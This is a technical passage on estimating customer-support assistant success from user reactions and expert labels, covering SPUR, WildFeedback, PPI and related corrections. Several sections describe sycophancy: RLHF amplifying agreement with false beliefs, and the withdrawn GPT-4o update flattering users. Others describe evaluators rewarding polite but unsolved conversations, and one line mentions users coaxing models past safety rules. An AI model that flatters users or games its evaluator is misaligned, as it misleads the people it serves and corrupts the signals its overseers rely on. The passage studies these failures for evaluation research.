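Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called SPUR. It starts from a small set of conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down:

1. GPT-4 reads each conversation together with its rating and lists up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
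2. GPT-4 condenses these lists into two short rubrics, one for each. The lists are too long for a single prompt, so it works in batches and carries the rubric from one batch into the next.
3. A language model applies the rubrics to conversations that nobody has rated.

The researchers also trained a cheaper model to reproduce individual rubric items, which makes it practical to score a large archive.

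No expert takes part in any of these steps, so even a perfect version of SPUR would predict only whether the user was satisfied. The company could replace the thumbs in step 1 with its 200 expert verdicts, and the rubric would then describe how customers tend to behave when experts approve of the assistant's work. The security company Check Point claims in *Reading Between the Lines* to have a version of SPUR that needs no labels at all.

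*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. It adapted SPUR's rubrics into nine signs of satisfaction, including gratitude, praise and a positive closing remark, and nine of dissatisfaction, including requests for revision, complaints about factual errors and unrealistic expectations. GPT-4 then checked every user message for these signs. About 12.8% of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations contained at least one, with 13,582 showing dissatisfaction and 5,447 showing satisfaction.

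Shi and colleagues then turned the complaints into preference pairs. The answer that had provoked a complaint became the rejected response. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a new answer to fit, which became the preferred response. The researchers used the resulting 20,281 comparisons to train language models directly, though a developer could train a reward model on the same data.

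They also compared GPT-4's labels with those of human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, similar to the agreement between people. But the annotators were judging whether the user seemed satisfied, so kappa could be high even if many users were satisfied with wrong answers.

### How much feedback the logs contain

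Implicit feedback is more common than explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant used by Google's developers. Over nine weeks, a sample of 372 developers sent it about 36,000 messages. A language model rated the sentiment of each follow-up message as a judgement of the previous answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive, while developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns.

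The sentiment ratings matched human readings in 75% of a sample. At first the model often misclassified pasted error messages as negative comments, so the researchers added a step that separated the developers' own words from the error logs. Support customers paste error messages too, and without this step a company would record precise fault reports as dissatisfaction. Average sentiment over four weeks correlated at only 0.15 with whether a developer used the tool in the next four weeks.

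Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback by reading the conversations. They annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. In 30 of the 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback, usually a rephrased request or a correction.

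This is hard to reconcile with the 12.8% in WildFeedback, which came from the same source. The sample is small and the definitions differ, although both studies count requests for a revision as dissatisfaction. Missed feedback could explain part of the gap. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label the same conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback they had marked. A transcript without a detected reaction may therefore contain one the language model missed.

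### Who reacts

Users who react are not a random sample. Suppose 5% of support customers with a solved problem say something clearly positive, and 30% of those with an unsolved one complain. If 70% of the 200,000 conversations are solved, the logs contain 7,000 positive reactions and 18,000 negative ones. Only 28% of the reactions are positive, so a company that treated them as representative would badly underestimate how often its assistant solves problems. In WildFeedback, 29% of the reactions are positive, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback.

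In the same example, 175,000 customers show no reaction, and 76% of them had their problem solved. Silence therefore makes success slightly more likely than in a random transcript, but not likely enough to count as a success. SPUR has no category for silence, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), which used SPUR as a baseline, had to treat a band of scores around zero as neutral.

Reactions also vary with conversation length. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, positive ones 6 and neutral ones 4. An evaluator trained on sentiment labels could learn to mark long conversations as failures, including ones where the assistant fixed a difficult problem.

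Some users praise answers that the developer would rather not encourage. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 prompts that had led to praise with 1,000 random ones from each of two collections, LMSYS and WildChat. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic. Many of those in LMSYS came from users who were trying to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules and encouraged it when it complied. In WildChat, though, the prompts that led to praise were also the clearest and most demanding on average.

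Users who react can also disagree with each other. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that models trained on everyone's reactions together tend to suppress minority preferences. Shi and colleagues deliberately filtered out such preferences from their test set by grouping prompts into 70 clusters and keeping the cases whose preferences were most typical of each. If most support customers want a quick answer and a few need every step spelled out, a test built this way could fail to show that an evaluator marks conversations those few found useful as failures.

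### What users can see to be wrong

Suppose a customer asks about a double charge, and the assistant replies that the second payment will reverse itself within five days. The customer thanks it and leaves. The company reverses such charges only on request, so an expert who knows the billing system would fail the conversation. Under WildFeedback's rubric, the conversation would still show gratitude and a positive closing remark.

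When labels come from users' sign-offs, courtesy is part of the label, so the developer is training the evaluator to track it. It was only a competing feature when the evaluator learned from expert labels. The sign-off labels may still look good, because they match 94% of the expert verdicts. But the 200 transcripts include 6 failures with polite sign-offs, which suggests about 6,000 in the archive, and all of those would enter training as successes.

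The opposite error occurs when the assistant is right but the customer can't tell. If a customer demands a refund that company policy excludes and objects when the assistant correctly declines, the exchange counts as dissatisfaction under the rubric's "unrealistic expectation" item. Nam and colleagues make the same point about developers, who may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

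How much this matters depends on how soon the user can test the answer. One developer in the Google study thanked the assistant after checking that its suggestion had fixed a build error. A customer whose router comes back online during the chat has also tested the answer. The customer with the double charge can't check the answer for five days, so any thanks given before then are weak evidence that it was right.

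### What users like

A user may also recognise a correct answer and prefer a different one. Some of these preferences are harmless, such as wanting bullet points, but a preference for being agreed with is more of a problem. Suppose a customer is sure that the router is faulty, when the cause is a loose cable. The customer may be happier if the assistant agrees and orders a replacement than if it questions the diagnosis.

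Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a modest preference for agreement can grow when a developer trains a language model against an evaluator. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the chance that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, and $r(x,y)$ the evaluator's score. The ideal result of training is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

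where $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If users prefer the agreeable answer in 62% of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model will score it about 0.5 points higher. Suppose that this gap is the same for all such answers and that the assistant initially agrees with a mistaken customer 20% of the time. With $\beta = 2$ the share rises to 40%, and with $\beta = 4$ to 65%, although users' preferences haven't changed.

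Agreement doesn't always increase. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction depends on whether answers that endorse the false belief are over-represented among high-scoring answers. If a model never endorses the belief, it has no such answers to amplify. But in their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

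In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

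Before OpenAI released the model, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of evidence that had gone into the reward. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. The expert testers' impressions were independent of that evidence but vague. OpenAI says that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Its release process also had no test for sycophancy.

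The incident doesn't show how much harm the thumbs ratings did by themselves. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with the double charge, which the customer eventually notices, but not with a mistake the user never discovers.

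### Reactions as a training signal

Shi and colleagues report that training on the version of WildFeedback with GPT-4's answers raised the length-corrected win rate of Phi 3, a small model, from 24.3% to 34.9% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Most of the gain probably came from GPT-4's answers, because training on GPT-4-written comparisons that involved no user reactions reached 32.5%. For Qwen 2, WildFeedback did worse than the alternative without user reactions when GPT-4 wrote the answers (39.4% against 40.6%) and better when Qwen 2 wrote its own (42.6% against 38.3%).

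Liu and colleagues separated these influences more carefully. They trained two language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in four ways. One was KTO, which trains a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they complained about. In the other three, the models learned to imitate new answers by GPT-4o-mini. One set answered random prompts, and the other two answered prompts where users had complained, first without the complaint in GPT-4o-mini's input and then with it. The table gives the results for WildChat, with GPT-4 judging answers to the 80 short questions in MT-Bench and 500 longer, harder ones from WildBench.

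| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers, random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers, prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

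Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench. It gave poor results on WildBench, where random prompts did best. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already precise, so a model trained to infer unstated wishes follows them less closely. KTO, which uses only whether the reaction was good or bad, barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

These experiments suggest that, at least on simpler tasks, the content of a complaint is more useful than the fact that someone complained. But they tested language models trained on reactions, and a language model judged the results, so they don't measure how well an evaluator trained on reactions would agree with experts.

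### Where users are the authority

One argument for using reactions is that customers know whether an explanation was clear to them, whether the conversation took too long and whether the assistant dealt with the request they had in mind. If experts call a reply clear but the customer couldn't follow it, the experts are wrong about whether it was clear to that customer. Shi and colleagues argue that paid annotators' preferences often differ from those of real users, so their labels have a selection problem too.

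Satisfaction is also hard for anyone but the user to judge. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well evaluators could predict the ratings that 90 Chinese speakers, many of them students, had given to 6,474 answers about recipes, gifts, travel and learning. A SPUR-style evaluator had a correlation of 0.13 with the users' ratings, though it could give only two of the five possible scores. General-purpose judges reached at most 0.21. An evaluator that also had a summary of each user's earlier ratings and requirements reached 0.36.

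Reusing a user's rating of a similar earlier answer did almost as well, at 0.33. Much of what an evaluator can predict about satisfaction therefore seems to depend on the rater, including how strict they are. This supports asking users directly when the goal is to measure their satisfaction. It also makes ratings a noisy measure of the answer itself. Even the best evaluator in the main test captured little of the variation in ratings.

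The support company wants to know whether the assistant correctly solved the problem, but customers can judge only part of this. A customer who writes "The connection is back" has observed the result, and an expert reading the transcript has no better evidence. When a customer replies "Thanks, that's very helpful" to a billing explanation, the company learns only that the customer believed it. Storing both replies as "satisfied" loses this distinction. The company could instead have the language model record what the customer observed separately from whether they seemed pleased, and train one evaluator for correctness and another for satisfaction.

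Later contacts can reveal experts' mistakes. If a customer writes again within a week about the same fault, the first repair probably failed, even if an expert judged from the transcript that it had worked. If the customer doesn't write again, that is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because some customers give up or switch provider instead.

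## Using expert labels to correct what the logs teach

Evaluators built through self-training, unsupervised search or user reactions can make systematic errors, such as passing unsolved conversations that ended politely. A few hundred expert labels may be too few to train a better evaluator, but the company can use them to estimate the average error. It can then subtract that error from its estimate of how often the assistant succeeds or from the loss that trains the next evaluator.

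### Correcting an average

Suppose the company's evaluator passes 80% of the 200,000 logs. To check this figure, the company draws 200 fresh transcripts at random and has experts judge them.

| | Experts: solved | Experts: unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 130 | 28 | 158 |
| Evaluator fails | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The evaluator passes 22 more of these transcripts than the experts do, so its pass rate is about 11 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from 80% gives a corrected success rate of 69%.

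This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the evaluator passes a transcript and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the experts' verdict. With $N$ logs $\tilde{x}_j$ and $n$ labelled cases $x_i$, the estimate of the class prior is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big).$$

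*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that this estimate is correct on average. The expected value of the first term is the evaluator's true pass rate, and that of the second is the same rate minus the experts' pass rate. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the experts' pass rate. The proof holds for any number of labels and for an evaluator of any quality.

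The correction works only if the labelled transcripts are a random sample of the same population as the logs and the evaluator has not learned from them. If the evaluator had memorised all 200 verdicts, its average error on them would be zero, and the correction would leave the rate at 80%.

The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f-y)}{n}.$$

With 200,000 logs, the first part is negligible, and the second gives a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The expert labels alone give an estimate of 68% with a standard error of 3.3 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels, so the company could score only 10,000 logs and still have a standard error of about 2.8 points.

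### Weighting the evaluator by its usefulness

PPI can be less precise than the labels alone if the evaluator is poor. An evaluator that passed 80% of transcripts at random would raise the standard error to 4.3 points, because the correction would only add noise. A tuned version known as PPI++ avoids this by giving the evaluator a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\pi}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\big(\bar{f}_{\text{logs}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}}\big), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

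$\bar{y}$ is the experts' pass rate, and the two values of $\bar{f}$ are the evaluator's pass rates on the logs and on the labelled cases. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula uses only the expert labels, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is ordinary PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen without looking at the labels, and its variance is smallest at $\lambda^*$.

For the company, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.68. The evaluator passed 79% of transcripts in the labelled sample and 80% in the logs, so the tuned estimate is $68\% + 0.68 \times 1\% = 68.7\%$. A simpler calculation uses the experts' approval rates, which were 82.3% for transcripts the evaluator passed and 14.3% for those it failed. Weighting these rates by the shares of logs the evaluator passed (80%) and failed (20%) also gives 68.7%.

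The tuned estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the evaluator's and the experts' verdicts, a large archive of logs reduces the variance by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.35, so 200 labels with the logs give an estimate about as precise as 309 labels without them. At the illustrative price of 5 dollars a label, the logs save the company about 545 dollars. This is a modest benefit from an evaluator that agrees with the experts on 83% of transcripts.

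The saving can be different when a developer compares two systems. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) studied this for machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* When both systems handle the same inputs, the share of labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the difference in people's ratings of the two outputs and the difference in the automatic metric's ratings. An evaluator could be good at recognising difficult support requests, which most versions of the assistant fail, but unable to tell which version handled a given request better. It would help to estimate one version's success rate but save few labels when comparing two versions.

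### What the correction leaves unchanged

PPI corrects an average but doesn't change the individual scores. If the labelled sample is typical, the evaluator still passes about 28,000 unsolved conversations in the archive and fails about 6,000 solved ones. The 69% figure can inform a release decision, but it doesn't make the evaluator a better monitor. An assistant trained on the evaluator's scores would still be rewarded for unsolved conversations that the evaluator passes.

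The correction also applies only to the population that the labels represent. To correct the success rate on billing conversations, the company would have to measure the evaluator's error on billing transcripts. About 60 of the 200 labels would be for billing transcripts, so if the evaluator's errors varied as much there as elsewhere, the standard error would be about 5 points.

### Correcting the training loss

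To change the scores themselves, a developer can apply the same correction to the loss used in self-training. Write $\hat{y}$ for the pseudo-label that the first evaluator gives a transcript and $f_\theta$ for the new evaluator. The corrected loss is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\hat{y}_j\big)}_{\text{pseudo-labels on logs}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{pseudo-labels on labelled cases}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)}_{\text{expert labels}}.$$

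The first evaluator gives pseudo-labels to the expert-labelled cases too. If these cases and the logs come from the same distribution, the first two terms cancel on average for any fixed $\theta$. The whole loss then has the same expected value as the loss against expert labels, even if the pseudo-labels are wrong.

In the self-training example, the first evaluator marked 83% of long, unsolved conversations as solved, and the next evaluator learned to pass all of them. These conversations made up 12% of the logs, so about 24 of 200 randomly labelled transcripts would belong to this group. Suppose the first evaluator marks 20 of the 24 as solved and the experts mark none. As shares of all cases, the corrected loss then contains this much evidence that long, unsolved conversations are solved:

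$$10\% - \frac{20}{200} + \frac{0}{200} = 0.$$

The misleading evidence from the wrong pseudo-labels disappears, whereas in ordinary self-training the 24 expert labels barely changed the result.

The correction increases variance. If the first evaluator had happened to mark 21 of the 24 as solved, the total would be $-0.5\%$. When the total is negative, the loss keeps falling without limit as the new evaluator's predictions move towards "unsolved". That would be the right direction here, but in another group chance could make it the wrong one. The non-negative estimator in positive-unlabelled learning is designed to prevent a similar problem. In general, with a large archive, the random error in the corrected loss depends on how much $\ell(f_\theta(x),y) - \ell(f_\theta(x),\hat{y})$ varies across the labelled cases. If the pseudo-labels are poor, this error can exceed the random error from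 training on the expert labels alone.

### Results on images and driving scenes

Schmutz, Humbert and Mattei (2022), in *Don't Fear the Unlabelled*, worked out this correction for a broad class of semi-supervised methods. They replace the pseudo-label loss with any loss $u$ that needs no expert labels and give it a weight $\lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u\big(f_\theta,\tilde{x}_j\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u\big(f_\theta,x_i\big)\right].$$

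This is the general form of semi-supervised training with one extra term subtracted. The paper also interprets it as fitting the expert labels under the constraint that the average of $u$ is the same on labelled cases and logs. If $u$ measures uncertainty, the evaluator has to be equally confident on both. A large $\lambda$ would otherwise let the logs determine the target, but with the correction $\lambda$ affects only the variance, at least in expectation.

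The best weight again depends on a correlation, this time between the expert loss and $u$. Any weight between zero and twice the best value makes the loss estimate less noisy than one from labels alone. But when Schmutz and colleagues tried to estimate the best weight from a few labels, the results were unsatisfactory.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, used the same loss as in the pseudo-label example, except that the first average also includes the labelled cases. They showed that this loss reproduces PPI when the only thing to estimate is an average. Because minimising it directly could make training unstable, they began with pseudo-labels alone and phased in the correction. For driving scenes, they switched the correction on only in the last pass through the data.

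The first three rows of the table come from Schmutz and colleagues, and the rest from Zhu and colleagues. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Labels only | Uncorrected loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, 1,000 labels, average accuracy over classes | 26.9 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 4,000 labels, accuracy | 87.3 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy on the worst class | 70.1 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
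| Objects of 100 kinds, 100 labels, accuracy | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Objects of 100 kinds, 2,000 labels, accuracy | 12.3 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Driving scenes, 1/16 of labels, detection precision | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| Driving scenes, 1/4 of labels, detection precision | 25.7 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The correction helped most on the skin images. One class is much more common than the others, and the uncorrected pseudo-labels assigned too many images to it, so adding unlabelled images made the classifier worse than one trained on the labelled images alone. With the correction, adding them made it better. The support company could have the same problem if most conversations in its archive are solved.

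The gain on CIFAR-10 overstates the benefit of the correction, because Schmutz and colleagues had modified the standard method, FixMatch, to suit their correction, and the modification lowered its accuracy. The original FixMatch scored 95.5 without any correction. On handwritten digits, where the classes are well separated, the correction left accuracy almost unchanged but made the predicted probabilities more reliable.

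The row with 100 labels is closest to the company's situation, with one label for each kind of object and about 10,000 images in total. Neither method improved much on using the labels alone. Those networks had a harder task than the company's, since they had to tell 100 classes apart, while the company needs only two and can start from a pretrained language model. But the correction doesn't make a very small labelled set sufficient.

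The first evaluator must be corrected with labels it was not trained on, so Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the labelled data. With 200 labels, the company could train the first evaluator on 100 and use the other 100 for the correction, but this would make the evaluator worse and the correction noisier.

### Accepting some bias in ABC-Align

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, argue that removing all the bias is a mistake when labels are scarce. Their method changes how training combines three gradients, which are the directions in which three sets of labels would move the evaluator:

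$$\hat{g} = a\,g_{\text{expert}} + b\,g_{\text{logs}} + (1-a-b)\,g_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

The first gradient comes from the expert labels, the second from pseudo-labels on the logs, and the third from pseudo-labels on the expert-labelled cases. Setting $a = b = 1$ gives the corrected loss described earlier. If $B$ is the average difference between the gradients from pseudo-labels and expert labels, the bias in $\hat{g}$ is $(1-a)B$, so only $a = 1$ removes it completely.

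Frankel and colleagues proved that the variance of any method with $a = 1$ has a floor of $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert labels in the training batch. The quantity $S$ is the part of the variation in the expert gradient that pseudo-labels can't predict. Adding more logs doesn't lower this floor. To minimise the total error of a single step with plentiful logs, the best choice is

$$a^* = \frac{\lVert B\rVert^2}{\lVert B\rVert^2 + S/n}.$$

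If $S/n$ is three times $\lVert B\rVert^2$, then $a^*$ is 0.25 and three quarters of the pseudo-labels' bias remains. The method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training and does not require the values of $B$ or $S$ in advance.

The researchers tested ABC-Align on reward models built from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, training only the layer that outputs the score. About 1% of roughly 80,000 preference comparisons kept their human labels. The rest had pseudo-labels, which they made by randomly flipping 20% of the human labels. ABC-Align reached an accuracy of 0.77 on held-out comparisons, compared with 0.70 for an earlier unbiased method called PP-SSL and 0.64 for human labels alone.

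Random flips are relatively harmless errors. In a more relevant test, 5% of the comparisons had human labels, and other reward models supplied the pseudo-labels. The researchers say these models' errors clustered around style, such as length and formatting.

| Pseudo-labels' agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
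| 74% | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 66% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

In the last row, the pseudo-labels came from an untrained scoring layer and agreed with people no more often than chance, yet ABC-Align beat training on human labels alone by 5 points. In theory, when the pseudo-labels are useless, ABC-Align should become an unbiased method like PP-SSL, which gained nothing. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a side effect on training. The 0.77 result is also hard to reconcile with another test in the paper, where ABC-Align reached only about 0.68 with five times as many human labels and half as many flipped pseudo-labels. These results need replication before developers rely on their size.

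The method also calls for caution because it minimises the error of each training step separately. Random errors from small batches partly cancel over many steps, while a bias keeps pushing in the same direction. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that removes the bias as training proceeds. For the support company, $a$ would be smallest when expert labels are scarce, and with a small $a$ the new evaluator would mostly learn the old one's target. It could then have higher overall accuracy and still pass most polite failures.

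### Modelling the evaluator's errors

PPI makes no assumption about why the evaluator and the experts disagree. Other methods estimate the evaluator's error rates and work backwards from them. In the labelled sample, the evaluator flagged 36 of the 64 unsolved conversations (56%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 136 solved ones (4.4%). Since it flags 20% of the logs, the failure rate $\theta$ should satisfy

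$$0.20 = 0.56\,\theta + 0.044\,(1-\theta).$$

Solving with unrounded rates gives about 30%, so the estimated success rate is 70%. This method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests.

| Method | Estimated success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 80% | 0.1 points, but biased |
| Expert labels alone | 68% | 3.3 points |
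| PPI | 69% | 2.8 points |
| Tuned PPI | 68.7% | 2.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 70% | about 4.5 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse than the expert labels alone in this example because it divides by the difference between the two error rates, which magnifies any mistake in estimating them. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. A maximum-likelihood version, which estimates the failure rate and both error rates together from all the data, performs as well as tuned PPI in large samples.

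The constrained version by Shen and colleagues uses the labelled cases to set a range for each error rate, then fits the rates within those ranges. For the company, the default ranges would be about 49% to 63% for the share of unsolved conversations the evaluator flags and 3% to 7% for the share of solved ones. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods including tuned PPI. When they grouped cases by the judge's confidence and fitted separate rates for each group, the reduction reached about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

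A wrong constraint can bias the estimate. Suppose the company fixed the evaluator's rate of flagging unsolved conversations at 70%, perhaps because an earlier test had found that figure, when the true rate is 56%. The estimated success rate would move to about 76%, and more logs would only make it look more precise. Shen and colleagues show in theory that when rates are fixed at wrong values, the bias remains as the data grow, while the variance shrinks. When failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate distorts the estimate most. Ranges built from the company's own labels are safer than fixed rates, though the theory doesn't cover them.

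A developer with several evaluators can instead fit a mixture model to their scores. Like positive-unlabelled learning, this treats the logs as a mixture of good and bad cases, but it also assumes that each of these two components has its own distribution of scores. The developer uses the logs to estimate the overall distribution and the expert labels to help identify the two components. The developer can then use the fitted model to estimate each evaluator's accuracy and the class prior.

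The assumption about the components is crucial. If courtesy affects all the evaluators' scores, those scores may separate polite conversations from the rest more clearly than solved from unsolved ones. The best fit could then put most polite but unsolved conversations in the "good" component. This can happen with any misspecified generative model when unlabelled data dominate. PPI has a narrower use, but its average remains correct even when every evaluator is wrong in the same way.

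### When there are very few labels

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample. With 15 labels instead of 200, the standard error in the PPI example would be about 10 points. The calculated standard error could also be far too small. The evaluator and the experts disagree on 17% of transcripts, so a random sample of 15 has a 6% chance of including no disagreements. The company would then make no correction, report 80%, and calculate a standard error of 0.1 points.

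*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a software package that reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. This cutoff is partly a judgement call, based loosely on simulations and on earlier work by Eyre and Madras, who found that PPI performs poorly with very few labels. The tuned weight is a particular problem because it is estimated from the same small sample. When that estimate is unreliable, the package moves it towards a more stable value.

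Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using for PPI when its squared correlation with human ratings is at least 0.4, and is too poor below 0.2. The company's evaluator, at 0.35, falls between these values. But analysing raw judge scores without the correction is worse. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. High agreement therefore does not justify treating the evaluator's scores as expert scores.

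### When the labelled cases are not a random sample

Suppose half the conversations in the archive are short and half are long, and the evaluator's pass rate is 2 points too high on the short ones and 20 points too high on the long ones. The average error is 11 points, so an overall pass rate of 80% should be corrected to 69%. If experts label only short conversations, PPI subtracts only 2 points and reports 78%, and the standard error does not reflect the mistake. The corrected training loss fails in the same way, because its two pseudo-label terms no longer cancel.

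Zhu and colleagues propose a version with weights for this situation. Each labelled case counts in proportion to

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{logs}}(x)}{p_{\text{labelled}}(x)},$$

so cases that are rarer among the labels than in the logs count for more. They proved that the expected loss is then correct if either the weights are right or the loss on pseudo-labels matches the average expert loss for each kind of case. This is why the method is called doubly robust. If the weights and the pseudo-labels are both wrong, it offers no protection. Zhu and colleagues left practical algorithms for mismatched data to future work.

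Labels can also be unrepresentative because they come from a different system. A company that updates its assistant may want to keep the old correction to avoid paying for new labels. Suppose the new version still solves 69% of problems but explains its failures more convincingly, so the evaluator passes 60% of unsolved conversations instead of 44%. The evaluator's overall pass rate rises to about 85%. With the old correction, PPI would give an estimate of 74% and Rogan-Gladen 79%, although the true rate is still 69%.

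Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the use of one set of judge error rates to correct the scores of two systems. If the judge's error rates differ between the systems, this shared correction introduces a bias that grows in proportion to $1/J$. Youden's $J$ is the share of correct answers that the judge passes minus the share of wrong answers that it passes. In simulations with a weak judge, a large enough difference in $J$ between the systems made the shared correction worse than no correction. Tuned PPI with separate labels for each system remained comparatively stable.

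Fiedler also compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones. In one comparison in the case study, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. Before reusing a correction, a developer therefore needs some expert labels for each system to check that the evaluator makes the same errors on both.

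## Testing what the evaluator measures, and testing again as the logs change

Before the support company uses the evaluator's individual verdicts to monitor conversations or train its assistant, it needs to know what those verdicts measure, which a corrected average doesn't show. To find out, the company needs new expert labels, because it has already used the original 200 to train the evaluator.

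### Fresh labels on random logs

The company draws 200 transcripts at random from the current logs, and experts judge them without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. Suppose they produce these illustrative results:

| | Experts: solved | Experts: unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Evaluator fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The evaluator agrees with the experts on 170 of the 200 transcripts, or 85%. An evaluator that always answered "solved" would agree on 70%. The evaluator also misses a third of the unsolved conversations, which matters more than overall agreement if the company wants a monitor. In a real check of the same size, *DART* (2026) reports that a judge looking for one kind of harmful output agreed with people on 82.5% of 200 cases and found 80.4% of the harmful ones. Those cases came from a stratified sample, so the figures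 may not hold for ordinary traffic.

The company must not use the fresh labels to make any decision about the evaluator, including which threshold or version to choose. If it tried 20 equally good evaluators on them, each with a true agreement rate of 85% and independent errors, the best would score nearly 90% by luck. Held-out pseudo-labels can't replace the fresh labels, because in the robotics experiments a validation loss based on assumed labels penalised correct predictions.

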